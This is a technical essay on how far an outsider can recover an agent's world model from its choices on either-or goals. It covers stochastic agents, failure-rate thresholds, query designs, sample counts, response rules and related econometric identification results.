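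The certification theorem of Lu and colleagues also extends to stochastic agents, but only when δ is below a quarter. The original theorem covers deterministic agents with δ below one half, and its error terms are proportional to 1/(1 − 2δ). After the substitution, this factor becomes 1/(1 − 4δ). Their algorithm, as printed, already uses the policy's most probable action, which is a majority reading, although the theorem assumes a deterministic policy.

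A nearly optimal stochastic agent reveals almost as much about its world model as a deterministic one. The general bounds for the two kinds of agent both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the sharper result that Richens and colleagues derive for small failure rates still holds with 2δ in place of δ. Cifuentes's remark that the extension to stochastic agents comes with "a slower rate of convergence" therefore seems too pessimistic.

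To explain why random agents should reveal less, the paper compares them with randomized algorithms, which often solve a problem with less insight than a deterministic method needs. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime using random trials and elementary facts about remainders, whereas the deterministic AKS algorithm relies on deeper algebra. The analogy is only partly convincing, because randomness makes the primality test simpler and faster but never helps the agent on an either-or goal, where the average of two bets can't beat the better one. Randomizing makes the agent succeed less often, and an agent that randomizes can know less than a deterministic agent with the same failure rate.

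### Why the guarantee stops at one half

An agent can keep its failure rate on these goals to at most one half without knowing anything about p. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its first move and then rings at the door 20 times as the goal requires. It succeeds with probability ½F + ½(1 − F) = ½ for every k and p. The best policy succeeds with probability at most 1, so the robot's chance of success is always at least half that of the best policy. Its failure rate is exactly one half at k = 20, where the better bet is certain to win, and smaller for every other k.

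The frequencies of such a robot are useless because it flashes as often as it rings at every k. Cifuentes's rule therefore gives x = 20 and an estimate of 1 in every environment.

Cifuentes argues that the proof needs δ < ½ only because its goals have two sides, which lets a ½-optimal agent choose evenly between them. If the outsider offered ten mutually exclusive forecasts instead of two, an agent that picked one at random would succeed at a tenth of the best rate on some goals, so its failure rate would be 0.9. Perhaps better-designed goals could make it possible to extract a model from any stochastic agent with δ below 1, as the original theorem does for deterministic agents.

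The procedure doesn't work when the agent's choices are random, as a simple example shows. Two environments have the same states and actions. In the first, the customer is shy and the door opens on one ring in ten. In the second, the customer is friendly and it opens on nine rings in ten. For any goal, of any depth and with any number of options, each environment has an optimal plan. The robot tosses a fair coin at the start to choose one of the two plans, then follows it to the end.

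Whether the customer is shy or friendly, the robot follows the right plan in half of its runs, so on every goal it achieves at least half of the best possible success rate. Its failure rate is therefore at most one half in both worlds. But its policy is the same in both, so anything an outsider computes from that policy must be the same too. Any single estimate of p is then wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the worlds. Moving the two probabilities towards 0 and 1 pushes this error towards one half, which is no better than always guessing 0.5 without querying the robot.

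The robot can choose randomly between the two plans even though a stochastic policy, as the theorem defines it, gives probabilities for the next action from the goal and the history alone, and so cannot remember a private coin flip. It can follow both plans for as long as they prescribe the same action and randomize at the first point where they differ. From then on, the history includes the action it took there, which shows which plan it is following.

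Watching the whole run doesn't let an outsider learn more from the robot's later moves, because after any given history they have the same probabilities in both worlds. The outsider could learn more by counting how often the door opens, but that measures the environment directly and doesn't need the agent.

The coin needn't be fair, and there can be more than two worlds. An agent that follows the optimal plan for world i with probability w_i has a failure rate of at most 1 − w_i in that world. With m worlds and equal weights, the failure rate is at most 1 − 1/m in each of them. So an agent that chooses uniformly among the optimal plans for ten worlds, each with a different behavior for the door, has a failure rate of at most 0.9 in every one.

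The same reasoning explains why the threshold is exactly one half. In the query at k = 10 with n = 20, "at most 10 openings" is practically certain in the shy world and practically impossible in the friendly one. An agent with failure rate δ must ring first in at least a fraction 1 − δ of its runs in the shy world, and flash first in at least the same fraction in the friendly world. If δ is below one half, the two fractions add up to more than 1, so no single policy can meet both requirements.

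Cifuentes concludes in the abstract that stochastic agents "cannot avoid learning their environment through the usage of randomization". This is right when the agent's failure rate is below one half, provided that rate holds for goals as deep as the queries. At one half or above, it is false, whatever goals the outsider chooses. Cifuentes is more accurate in the closing discussion, which includes the point that a stochastic agent can act on a mixture of strategies and avoid learning precisely which are best.

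Summaries can easily miss this difference. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes the original theorem as giving accurate models "even for agents that usually fail". That is correct for a deterministic agent. If it bets on "at most 10" in the friendly world, it almost always fails, so even allowing a failure rate of 0.99 rules out that bet. A stochastic agent can hedge within a single goal, so allowing a failure rate of 0.99 rules out very little.

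However, an agent that hedges still reveals something about p if it keeps its failure rate on goals with many options. Suppose the same policy had a failure rate of 0.6 in three worlds with clearly different values of p, and an outsider set a goal with three options, each almost certain to succeed in a different world and almost certain to fail in the other two. The agent would have to choose each option in at least 40% of its runs, which is impossible because the total would exceed 100%. In general, at most 1/(1 − δ) well-separated values of p can be compatible with the same policy once the goals are deep enough to tell them apart. With δ = 0.6, an outsider could in principle narrow p down to two values. Cifuentes is right that an agent with a failure rate of one half may have no information about p if it is given only two-sided goals, but to keep that failure rate on goals with more options,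 it must have enough information to narrow p down to a shortlist.

### When the guarantee lapses but the estimate is still good

The condition δ < ½ is sufficient for recovering p, but the procedure would still estimate p well for many agents that violate it. This matters for language models because their measured failure rates combine several factors that have little to do with their forecasts.

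Temperature is the simplest case. Suppose a model answers each query with a single token and, whatever k is, places the better bet in 90% of runs at T = 1, a failure rate of 0.10. At T = 2 it places the better bet in 75% of runs (a failure rate of 0.25), and at T = 4 in 63% (0.37). The majority choice is the same at all three temperatures and x is 6 every time, but the error bound rises from 0.21 to 0.24 to 0.29. At high enough temperatures the bound is nearly useless, though the majority choice still gives x exactly if the frequencies are exact. This holds only for single-token answers, because if the model reasons before it answers, changing the temperature can reverse the majority.

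If the model gets even one easy query wrong in 60% of runs, perhaps because of the query's wording, the worst-case δ exceeds one half and the guarantee no longer holds. The estimate can also be badly wrong. If the robot wrongly prefers to flash at k = 18 but chooses correctly at every other k, the last k at which it prefers flashing is 18, and Cifuentes's estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.90.

Nayebi uses an estimator that is much less sensitive to this. It adds up the frequency of flashing over all k from 0 to n, subtracts one half and divides by n. For a perfect robot, the sum is 7 and the estimate is 0.325. The blunder at k = 18 can add at most 1 to the sum, so it can raise the estimate by at most 0.05. A robot that tosses a coin on every query gets an estimate of exactly 0.5.

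Nayebi's theorem assumes only a bound on the average failure rate, taken over all the queries for all the transitions, and it applies to stochastic policies. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because only part of its bound on the average error shrinks as the goals get longer. The fixed part is the average failure rate divided by a number below 1, which depends on where one draws the line between close bets and clear ones. For an agent with an average failure rate of 0.05, the bound is therefore never below 0.05, however many trials each goal contains. The fixed part remains because a bound on the average allows mistakes anywhere, while the worst-case assumption confines them to a region around the switch point that narrows relative to the number of trials as that number grows.

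The third complication is that an agent can bet well and then fail to finish. The goal with 20 trials has 41 sub-goals. If the robot has a 2% chance of abandoning the task at each one, its failure rate is 56% even if every opening bet is right. With a 1% chance, the failure rate passes one half at 34 trials. Cifuentes's statement that the error goes to zero as n grows assumes a fixed δ. For an agent like this one, δ rises with n, so the theorem guarantees only limited accuracy. The limit is less severe for a deterministic agent, because any failure rate below 1 still yields some bound.

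Here, though, the outsider may be able to separate the two kinds of failure. After the first move, the robot's task is the same on both routes, so abandoning it should reduce both success rates by the same factor. The outsider could measure that factor by asking the robot to ring at the closed door 20 times, regardless of what the door does. A perfect robot always achieves this goal, so the robot's success rate on it, s, is the chance that it carries the task through. The failure rate relevant to the bet is then 1 − (1 − δ)/s. With δ = 0.56 and s = 0.44, this is zero, so the majority reading regains its full guarantee. The correction is valid only if the robot is equally persistent after both opening moves, which is plausible but would need checking.

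One of Nayebi's set-ups, designed for agents that see only part of their environment, avoids the problem. The agent reports its bet, the report has no effect on the world, and the environment then executes a prescribed sequence of actions. The failure rate therefore measures only the quality of the bets.

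## How many queries does it take, and which ones?

If an outsider can see the agent's choices exactly, about seven queries are enough to estimate one transition probability from goals with 100 trials. If the agent samples its choices and the outsider sees only the samples, the same estimate takes hundreds of runs, or thousands if the queries are poorly planned. The type of either-or goal also matters, because the same failure rate blurs the estimate far more for some types than for others.

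### Finding the switch point by halving

Richens and colleagues present the procedure as a scan that raises k one step at a time and can take up to n + 1 queries. They remark that a binary search would need far fewer. In a binary search, the outsider starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining values after each answer. For the robot with p = 0.35 and n = 20, the outsider asks about k = 9 and the robot rings first, so the switch is at 9 or below. The robot then flashes first at k = 4 and k = 6 and rings first at k = 7, so the switch is at 7. The search takes four queries, while a scan from k = 0 would take eight.

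The search takes log₂(n + 1) queries, rounded up, which is 7 for n = 100. No plan based on two-way answers can guarantee fewer, because the switch can be in 101 places and six answers can distinguish only 64 cases.

These counts apply to a deterministic agent, which needs one run per query, and to a stochastic agent whose probabilities the outsider can read directly, for example from the log-probabilities of a one-token answer.

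Binary search normally assumes that the answers switch only once. A stochastic agent can waver near the switch, so the search may stop at a different k from Cifuentes's x. The error bound still holds, because its proof needs only a neighbouring pair, k and k + 1, where the agent flashes at least as often as it rings at k and rings more often than it flashes at k + 1. The first condition means that the chance of more than k openings is at least (1 − 2δ)/(2 − 2δ). The second puts the same lower limit on the chance of at most k + 1 openings. The bound follows from these two inequalities.

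Binary search always finds such a pair. It keeps a lower value of k at which the agent leans towards flashing and a higher one at which it leans towards ringing, and stops when the two are neighbours. It can start from k = −1 and k = n, because "more than −1" cannot fail at the first and "at most n" cannot fail at the second, so a competent agent's preference at both is known in advance.

The search also avoids many isolated blunders. The search above never queries k = 18, so the blunder there that ruins Cifuentes's estimate has no effect. A blunder at k = 9 would still move the estimate to 0.45. The outsider can't tell in advance which queries the search will need, so a guarantee still requires a low failure rate on all of them.

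An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If each takes seven queries, an outsider who gets exact answers needs 14,000 queries to recover the whole model.

### How many samples settle one query?

Suppose now that the outsider sees only samples, takes N of them at one value of k and goes with the majority. Let the agent's true frequency for the option it prefers be ½ + γ, where γ is the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, says that the samples point to the wrong option with probability at most exp(−2Nγ²). To keep this chance below η, the outsider needs

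N = ln(1/η)/(2γ²).

Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed, and at an exact 50/50 split no number is enough. The outsider therefore has to pick a margin and accept either result when the agent's preference is weaker than that.

Accepting either result has a price. With γ = 0.1, a majority for flashing shows only that the agent flashes in at least 40% of runs, apart from the small error chance η. The argument that doubled the failure rate divided δ by the agent's choice frequency, which was at least ½. The frequency is now at least ½ − γ, so the effective failure rate is

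2δ/(1 − 2γ).

For γ = 0.1 this is 2.5δ. It has to stay below 1, so the agent's own failure rate δ must be below ½ − γ, or 0.4 here.

If n = 100, γ = 0.1, and we allow a 5% chance that at least one of the seven votes is wrong, each vote can have an error chance of 0.05/7. That requires N = ln(140)/0.02, or about 247 samples per vote, and about 1,700 samples for all seven thresholds. The linear scan would need about 380 samples at each of 100 thresholds, or 38,000 in total.

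The next table shows other margins for an agent with δ = 0.2 and a true p of 0.35. The estimates are midpoints, (x + ½)/n. If the outsider knew the choice frequencies exactly, the estimates would range from 0.325 to 0.355.

| Margin γ | Samples per threshold | Samples per probability | Effective failure rate | Possible estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 988 | 6,900 | 0.44 | 0.325 to 0.365 |
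| 0.1 | 247 | 1,700 | 0.50 | 0.325 to 0.365 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 430 | 0.67 | 0.315 to 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 190 | 1 | no guarantee |

A margin of 0.2 looks like the best choice for this agent. It needs a quarter as many queries as a margin of 0.1 and raises the largest possible error from 0.025 to 0.035. An agent with δ = 0.35 would need a margin below 0.15.

At 1,700 samples each, estimating 2,000 transition probabilities takes about 3.5 million runs, or 40 days if each run takes a second and the outsider does them one after another. The 5% error chance applies to each probability separately, so misleading votes could affect as many as 100 of the 2,000 estimates. For a 95% chance that no vote is misleading, the outsider would need about 630 samples per threshold, or 8.8 million runs in total.

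In many environments, the outsider can save queries by asking about k = 0 first. In the 20-state test environment of Richens and colleagues, each state-action pair leads to at most five next states, so at least 1,500 of the 2,000 probabilities are zero. Most of these zeros then need only one threshold, and the total falls from 3.5 million queries to about 1.4 million. However, the outsider also records any probability below about 0.007 as zero.

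The formula assumes independent samples. If the outsider picks a new wording at random for every run, the samples are independent draws from the average over wordings, so the counts above apply to that average unchanged.

### Noisy binary search

The plan above wastes samples because it uses 247 at every threshold, whether easy or hard. For n = 100 and p = 0.35, if the agent leans the right way at every threshold, the search tests k = 49, 24, 36, 30, 33, 34 and 35. At k = 49, an agent with δ = 0.2 has to ring in about 80% of runs, so 28 samples would settle the vote. But four of the seven thresholds are between 33 and 36, where the agent may be close to indifferent. The vote there may be meaningless even with a thousand samples, though either result leaves the estimate close to p.

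Information theory gives a rough lower limit on the number of samples. A sample from a 60/40 choice carries at most 1 − H(0.4) = 0.029 bits about which option the agent prefers, where H(0.4) is the entropy of the choice in bits. Picking one of 101 possible switch points takes log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits, so the outsider needs at least about 230 samples per transition probability if the agent's choices are 60/40 at every threshold. Allowing a 5% chance of error lowers this to about 210. The plan with fixed votes uses more than seven times as many.

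Noisy binary search closes most of the gap by changing k after every sample. It works as follows.

1. Give each of the 101 possible switch points the same weight.
2. Ask about the k that divides the total weight in half, and take one sample.
3. If the agent rings, multiply the weight of every switch point at or below k by 0.6 and of every one above it by 0.4. If it flashes, do the opposite.
4. Repeat until one switch point holds 95% of the weight.

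One sample never rules out any switch point, so a misleading answer adds only a few extra samples later. Because k always splits the weight evenly, each sample yields close to the full 0.029 bits until the last stage. That stage is slower because the outsider has to rule out the neighbours on both sides. At a 60/40 threshold, one sample changes the log-odds between two neighbouring switch points by 0.08 on average. Going from even odds to 19 to 1 takes a change of 2.94, or about 36 samples on each side. This brings the total to around 300 samples.

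The procedure needs a value for the agent's reliability, here 0.6. If the agent is more reliable than that, the procedure adjusts the weights less than it could after each answer. If the agent is nearly indifferent at several thresholds, the weight shifts among them and the search settles on one more or less by chance. That is acceptable for the same reason as before, as long as the agent is indifferent only near the switch. A wording that puts the agent on the wrong side at k = 49 would still cause a serious error, because more samples at k = 49 would only reinforce the mistake.

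An even simpler rule raises k by one whenever the agent flashes and lowers it by one whenever it rings. Hearing tests work in much the same way, making a tone quieter when the listener hears it and louder when the listener doesn't. The value of k drifts to the point where the two first moves are equally common, then hovers around it. The rule works without any assumption about reliability, but it is slow if it starts far away. From k = 49, an agent that rings in 80% of runs lowers k by 0.6 per sample on average. At that rate k would reach 34 in 25 samples, but it takes longer in practice because the drift weakens near the switch.

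### Runs of openings and runs of misses

Every query so far has offered a choice between "at most k" and "more than k". For n = 100, the formal version of such a goal lists about 10³⁰ sequences. A language model can be given the same goal in one sentence, but an agent that takes goals in formal logic would need a shorter formal version.

Cifuentes's Theorem 4 uses goals with only two sequences. The robot may take action a first and then see the door open r times in a row, or take action b first and then see it stay shut m times in a row. The best chances of success are pʳ and (1 − p)ᵐ. Taking logarithms, the better bet is the run of openings as long as

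r/m ≤ ln(1 − p)/ln p.

The outsider fixes m = n, searches for the r at which the agent switches, and solves this equation for p. For p = 0.35 the right-hand side is 0.410. With n = 20, a perfect robot chooses the openings up to r = 8 and the misses from r = 9. The midpoint of 8/20 and 9/20 gives an estimate of 0.356 for p.

The equation works best when p is at most ½, so the outsider first asks the robot to choose between one opening and one miss. If the robot chooses the opening, the outsider swaps the roles of openings and misses. This check adds one query, so with binary search the design needs about eight queries at n = 100.

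Cifuentes proves that the error is at most of order log n/n for a deterministic agent that is optimal on goals of depth 2n + 1. If the agent has a failure rate δ below ½, the order is the same, but the goals must reach depth 6n + 1 because runs of openings may need to be 3n long. (The bound at the end of the printed proof divides its δ term by n once more than the preceding step justifies, which doesn't affect the order.) The general bound for thresholds shrinks only as 1/√n. Richens and colleagues had used nearly the same design as Cifuentes in their experiments because it was simpler to implement, and they expected its error bounds to be weaker than those of the threshold design.

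The logarithm comes from rare transitions, which are hard to measure with runs. If the door opens on one ring in 100, a perfect robot choosing between one opening and n misses in a row chooses the misses until n reaches 459. An outsider who stops before that records p as zero. With thresholds, 69 trials are enough to show that p isn't zero.

### Neighbouring counts

Lu and colleagues ask the agent to choose between getting exactly r openings in n trials and getting exactly r + 1. The two chances are neighbouring bars in the histogram of the binomial distribution, and the ratio of the second to the first is

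(n − r)p/((r + 1)(1 − p)).

It is above 1 when p > (r + 1)/(n + 1). Each query therefore compares p directly with a point on an evenly spaced grid, without using the median. If the agent first chooses "exactly r" at r = k, the estimate is (k + ½)/(n + 1). For the robot with n = 20, this gives 7.5/21, or 0.357.

Their theorem, for a deterministic agent with δ below ½, is

|estimate − p| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

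Their algorithm scans r with n queries per transition, though binary search also works here. The theorem covers only transitions that pass a check comparing the agent's choices with the true p or a good estimate of it, such as one from a simulator or logged data. The algorithm doesn't use p to compute its own estimate, so someone who knows nothing about the environment can compute that estimate but can't certify it. This makes the method more suitable for auditing an agent in a known test environment than for learning about an unknown one.

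The first term of the bound shrinks as n grows, but the second does not. At δ = 0.2 and p = 0.35, the second term is 0.076 for goals of any depth.

### Why the failure rate blurs some designs more than others

One calculation explains how all three designs respond to δ. A particular series of n trials with X openings has probability pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, and the logarithm of that probability changes with p at the rate (X − np)/(p(1 − p)). For a bet that many series can win, X is replaced by its average over the winning series. Each bet's excess is this average minus the number of openings expected from the bet's own trials. If D is the difference between the two bets' excesses, the logarithm of the ratio of their chances changes with p at the rate D/(p(1 − p)).

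An agent with failure rate δ can back the wrong bet only while that logarithm is between ln(1 − δ) and −ln(1 − δ). The agent's choices therefore leave p uncertain by roughly

± |ln(1 − δ)| × p(1 − p)/D,

on top of the spacing of the grid. A design resists δ if its two bets win with very different numbers of openings.

More trials make the grid finer, but with neighbouring counts the two bets are always one opening apart (D = 1). Neighbouring bars near the peak of the histogram are almost equally tall, so the δ term doesn't shrink. The odds p/(1 − p) inferred from the agent's choices can be off by a factor of up to 1/(1 − δ), whatever n is.

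With thresholds, D is the average count in the upper half of the distribution minus the average in the lower half, or about 1.6 standard deviations. It grows as √n, so the uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n. With runs, one bet consists entirely of openings and the other entirely of misses, so D grows in proportion to n. At n = 100 and p = 0.35, D is 1 for neighbouring counts, 7.6 for thresholds and 62 for runs.

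These formulas apply to deterministic agents. For a stochastic agent, the outsider can again replace δ with 2δ, because each design offers two mutually exclusive bets. If the choice frequencies come from votes with margin γ, the replacement is 2δ/(1 − 2γ). The two theorems then hold for stochastic agents when δ is below ¼, or below 0.2 with votes at γ = 0.1.

Both limits look stricter than necessary. Cifuentes says the condition δ < ½ only simplifies the proof of Theorem 4. The proof uses it once, to conclude that p is at most ⅔ when the agent backs a single miss over a single opening. Any effective failure rate below 1 still gives p ≤ 1/(2 − δ), which keeps p away from 1. The argument should therefore work for stochastic agents up to δ = ½, with larger constants. The same is true of neighbouring counts, since the statement about odds holds for any effective failure rate below 1.

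The table compares the designs for a stochastic agent with δ = 0.2, p = 0.35 and known choice frequencies. All estimates are midpoints.

| Pair of bets | Possible estimates, n = 20 | Possible estimates, n = 100 | Best chance of success near the switch, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most k, or more than k | 0.275 to 0.375 | 0.325 to 0.355 | 0.55 |
| r openings in a row, or n misses in a row | 0.336 or 0.356 | 0.348 or 0.352 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
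| Exactly r, or exactly r + 1 | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.47 | 0.08 |

Going by the estimates alone, runs are far better than the other two designs. Binary search needs seven or eight queries in each design, so the number of thresholds doesn't favor any of them. Runs need fewer samples per threshold. At n = 100 the agent can be indifferent only at r = 41, and at every other r it has to make the better bet in at least 68% of runs, so about 75 samples are enough to decide each vote.

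### The price of resisting δ

The last column of the table shows the problem with runs. Near the switch at n = 100, even a perfect robot would win its bet only about twice in 10¹⁹ attempts. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would win at least 1.6 times in 10¹⁹, which nobody can check. At n = 20, measuring the success rate to within 5% of its value would take about 270 attempts for a threshold query, 1,800 for neighbouring counts and 1.8 million for runs.

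Other goals built from trials of a single transition have the same trade-off as Cifuentes's. Two bets can differ greatly in their numbers of openings only if each requires a count far from the expected one, and such counts are improbable. If each bet has a chance of one half, their averages can't be more than two standard deviations apart, so D can't grow faster than √n. Any such design that shrinks the effect of δ faster than 1/√n must therefore have the agent compare increasingly unlikely events.

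A real agent's competence probably doesn't extend that far. A language model that is good at judging whether 35 openings in 100 rings is a lot may have no sensible preference between 41 openings in a row and 100 misses in a row, and may just say that both are impossible. If it knows p, it could instead compare them using algebra, and the query would work very well. The theorem assumes a low failure rate on these goals, and how well a particular model fits that assumption has to be tested.

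Another weakness of runs is that the two bets differ in length. An agent with a 2% chance of abandoning the task at each sub-goal is more likely to abandon a run of 100 misses than a run of 41 openings, and if it takes this into account, it will favour the shorter run. For p = 0.35, the estimate then tends to 0.358 as n grows, so a small error remains however long the goals are. With thresholds and neighbouring counts, both bets have the same length and the effect cancels.

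Neighbouring counts have a smaller advantage over thresholds than the bounds suggest. At n = 100 and δ = 0.01, Lu and colleagues' bound for neighbouring counts is 0.007, while Richens and colleagues' general bound for thresholds is 0.048, but most of that difference arises because the second bound is loose. At this failure rate and p = 0.35, a deterministic agent has no freedom in its choices under either design. Thresholds give an estimate of 0.345 and neighbouring counts give 0.351, both within 0.005 of the true value. As δ grows, thresholds are clearly better.

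Thresholds seem the best default for language models. A good agent wins more than half the time, so the outsider can measure its failure rate with a few hundred attempts, and the goal fits in one sentence. Runs could serve as an additional check at small n, where the events are rare but still happen. At n = 20, the better bet succeeds about twice in 10,000 attempts.

### How much could a single goal reveal?

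All these queries change the goal each time. An outsider could instead give the agent one goal and read its entire policy, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* calculates exactly how much that could reveal. It considers an agent that collects rewards for being in certain states. The outsider starts by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which deterministic policy is optimal. If the environment has S states and A actions, and the reward isn't the same everywhere, the outsider gains exactly S × log₂ A bits of information about the environment.

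The proof relies on counting policies. A policy that looks only at the current state chooses one of A actions in each of S states, so there are Aˢ such policies. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, because a tie requires an exact coincidence between probabilities. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments, since swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment that favours one policy into one that favours another. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to one of Aˢ equal parts. The result holds for discounted rewards, rewards over a fixed period and long-run average rewards.

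With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to 46 bits. Recording all the transition probabilities in whole percentages takes about 7,200 bits, given that the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to 100%. One optimal policy supplies less than 1% of that. The optimal policy for each further reward function adds at most 46 bits, so an outsider would need more than 150 such policies, and probably many more, because their information would overlap.

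By the same accounting, binary search over either-or goals is reasonably efficient when the answers are exact. Its 14,000 queries return at most 14,000 bits, about twice the minimum for a model of this precision. The queries can also target a chosen probability, and seven threshold queries narrow it to a range of about one percentage point if the agent is perfect. A policy for one reward function shows which action is best in each state, which constrains the probabilities jointly but may leave any one of them almost unrestricted.

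## Do choice frequencies reveal more than the choices themselves?

If the robot rings first in 52% of runs on one query and in 95% on another, the majority reading gives the same answer for both. The percentages suggest that the choice was close on the first query and easy on the second. A frequency reading uses this extra information, but it needs a response rule, a formula that links the success chances of the two bets to how often the agent picks each. An outsider who knows the rule can estimate a transition probability from a few hundred runs of one short goal. With the wrong rule, the same runs give a precise but incorrect estimate.

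### One short goal and a softmax chooser

The shortest either-or goal has a single trial and a depth of 3, compared with 41 for 20 trials. The robot can ring first and then see the door stay shut on one ring, or flash its lamp first and then see the door open. F is now the chance that the door stays shut, so the chance that it opens is p = 1 − F. If a good agent rings first in most runs, the majority reading shows only that p is unlikely to be much above one half.

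Suppose the robot gives each bet a weight of exp(β × its chance of success) and picks the bets in proportion to their weights. This is the softmax formula from token sampling, with success chances in place of scores. The number β says how sharply the robot responds to a difference between the bets. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and at a very large β it almost always takes the better bet. The frequency of ringing first is

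q = exp(βF) / (exp(βF) + exp(β(1 − F))) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2F − 1))),

and taking the log-odds of q undoes the formula:

F = ½ + ln(q/(1 − q))/(2β).

With β = 4 and q = 0.73, the log-odds are 0.995 and F is 0.62, so the door opens on about 38 rings in 100. A robot that never slipped would ring first whenever F was above one half, so its choices would be the same at 0.62 and 0.95. The softmax robot slips more often when the bets are close, so we can estimate how close they are from how often it slips.

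With 400 runs, the standard error of q is 0.022. A small change in q corresponds to a change in F that is 1/(2βq(1 − q)) times as large. This factor is 0.63 here, so the standard error of F is 0.014. Long goals still help to estimate p if β is known. On the 20-trial query at k = 6, F changes 3.7 times as fast as p, so 400 runs would estimate p with a standard error of about 0.004.

The outsider can measure β with an anchor query, one whose success chances are already known. The bet "at most 1 opening in 1 ring" cannot fail, so F = 1 and the log-odds of choosing it equal β. At β = 4 the robot places this bet in 98.2% of runs. In 400 runs it would make about seven mistakes, so the estimate of β would have an error of ±0.38, which raises the error of F from 0.014 to 0.018. At β = 10 it would make one mistake in 22,000 runs, so this anchor would be useless. A bet with a known chance below 1,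 such as at least one head in two coin tosses, works better.

β also depends on the temperature. If a language model answers with a single token, halving the temperature doubles β. If it reasons first, the outsider has to run the anchors again at every setting.

### A chooser that matches probabilities

Another robot knows F exactly and rings first with frequency q = F, which psychologists call probability matching. It acts as if it imagined one ring of the door and bet on the result, so its behavior is related to posterior sampling, a form of deliberate randomization. A language model could plausibly behave this way too, since training on text rewards it for giving each possible next word its true probability.

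For this robot, q = 0.73 means F = 0.73, so the door opens on 27 rings in 100. The softmax reading gave 38 in 100. The gap is about four times the combined standard error, and more runs would only make both estimates more precise.

A low failure rate doesn't rule this robot out. When F is at least one half, the matching robot picks the worse bet in a share 1 − F of its runs, and the relative gap between the bets is (2F − 1)/F. Its failure rate on the query is the product,

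(1 − F)(2F − 1)/F = 3 − 2F − 1/F,

which is largest at F = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The maximum is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. The softmax robot with β = 4 never exceeds about 0.11. An outsider who only checks competence would pass both of them, and the theorem of Cifuentes covers both. The matching robot randomizes on every uncertain bet although it has nothing left to learn.

The 0.17 limit also holds when the two bets don't cover every possibility, provided the robot chooses each bet in proportion to its chance of success. The limit doesn't hold when there are many options. With one bet that succeeds 20% of the time and 80 bets that succeed 1% of the time, a robot that chooses proportionally has a failure rate of 0.76.

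The table gives the frequency of picking a bet with success chance F under three response rules.

| F | Softmax, β = 4 | Softmax, β = 2 | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

All three rules favour the better bet whenever F is above one half, so the majority reading is right for all three robots. The frequency reading is right only if the outsider assumes the rule the robot uses. For F between 0.5 and 0.7, softmax with β = 2 is so close to matching that an outsider would need thousands of runs to tell them apart, but 400 runs are enough at F = 0.9.

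The rules also lead to different choices between rare events. Suppose p = 0.35 and the outsider offers 30 openings in a row against 100 misses in a row. Both chances are below one in a trillion, so a softmax robot that weighs the chances themselves picks each option about half the time. But the openings are about 100,000 times likelier than the misses, so the robot succeeds only about half as often as it could. A robot that chooses in proportion to the chances would almost never pick the misses. The run design from the previous section, which best resisted a high failure rate, is therefore useless with the softmax robot.

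### What economists have proved

Economists have long used choice frequencies to estimate quantities, mostly to learn what people want. Their main tool is the dynamic discrete choice model, in which a person in some state picks one of several options, and the choice affects both the present payoff and the next state. In the version that goes back to the economist John Rust, the person always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a shock that only the person sees, so the choices look random to the researcher. If the shocks follow a type-1 extreme value distribution, the choice frequencies obey the softmax formula exactly, and a larger spread of shocks has the same effect as a smaller β.

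Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that a researcher can recover differences in value from these frequencies. Under the softmax formula, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' frequencies equals the difference between their values, where an option's value includes everything the person expects to follow from it. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) adds that these differences, together with the transition probabilities, capture everything the model implies about the data. But the frequencies alone don't separate what the person wants, how patient they are and what they expect, because all three affect an option's value.

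Econometricians call a model identified if only one set of values for its unknowns could have produced the data. Richens and colleagues use the word in this sense when they call the world model identifiable from the agent's policy. Rust had shown that dynamic discrete choice models are generally not identified, and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed what a researcher must fix to identify them: the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor (how much the person values the future) and the present and future payoffs of one reference option. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other options then fits the data. A researcher who fixes those items differently gets different payoffs that fit equally well. As a result, the choices of a person who plans ahead can always be reproduced by a person who cares only about the present and has different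 tastes, a point Magnac and Thesmar credit to Charles Manski.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) counts 2JK equations and 2JK + J + 1 unknowns for a model with J states and K actions, so the researcher needs at least J + 1 further restrictions. The delivery example, with three states and three actions, has 18 equations in 22 unknowns.

This count treats the person's beliefs as known. Economists usually get them by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people expect the transition probabilities observed in the data. Magnac and Thesmar call this "quite a strong assumption though not surprising". *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) still describes it as standard in the field, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it to estimate people's expectations directly from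 the observed transitions. These methods assume the world model and infer the goals, the reverse of the either-or procedure.

### Recovering beliefs and payoffs together

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, drop the assumption of rational expectations and try to recover beliefs and payoffs together. They study people whose time is limited, such as workers approaching retirement. As the end comes closer, the value of reaching any given state changes, while the immediate payoffs and the beliefs stay the same. Subtracting the log-odds between two options at one date from the log-odds at the next therefore cancels the immediate payoffs. This leaves the discount factor, times the difference between the person's beliefs about the next state under the two options, times the change in the value of those states. With enough dates, the researcher can eliminate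 the unknown values and solve for the beliefs with an explicit formula.

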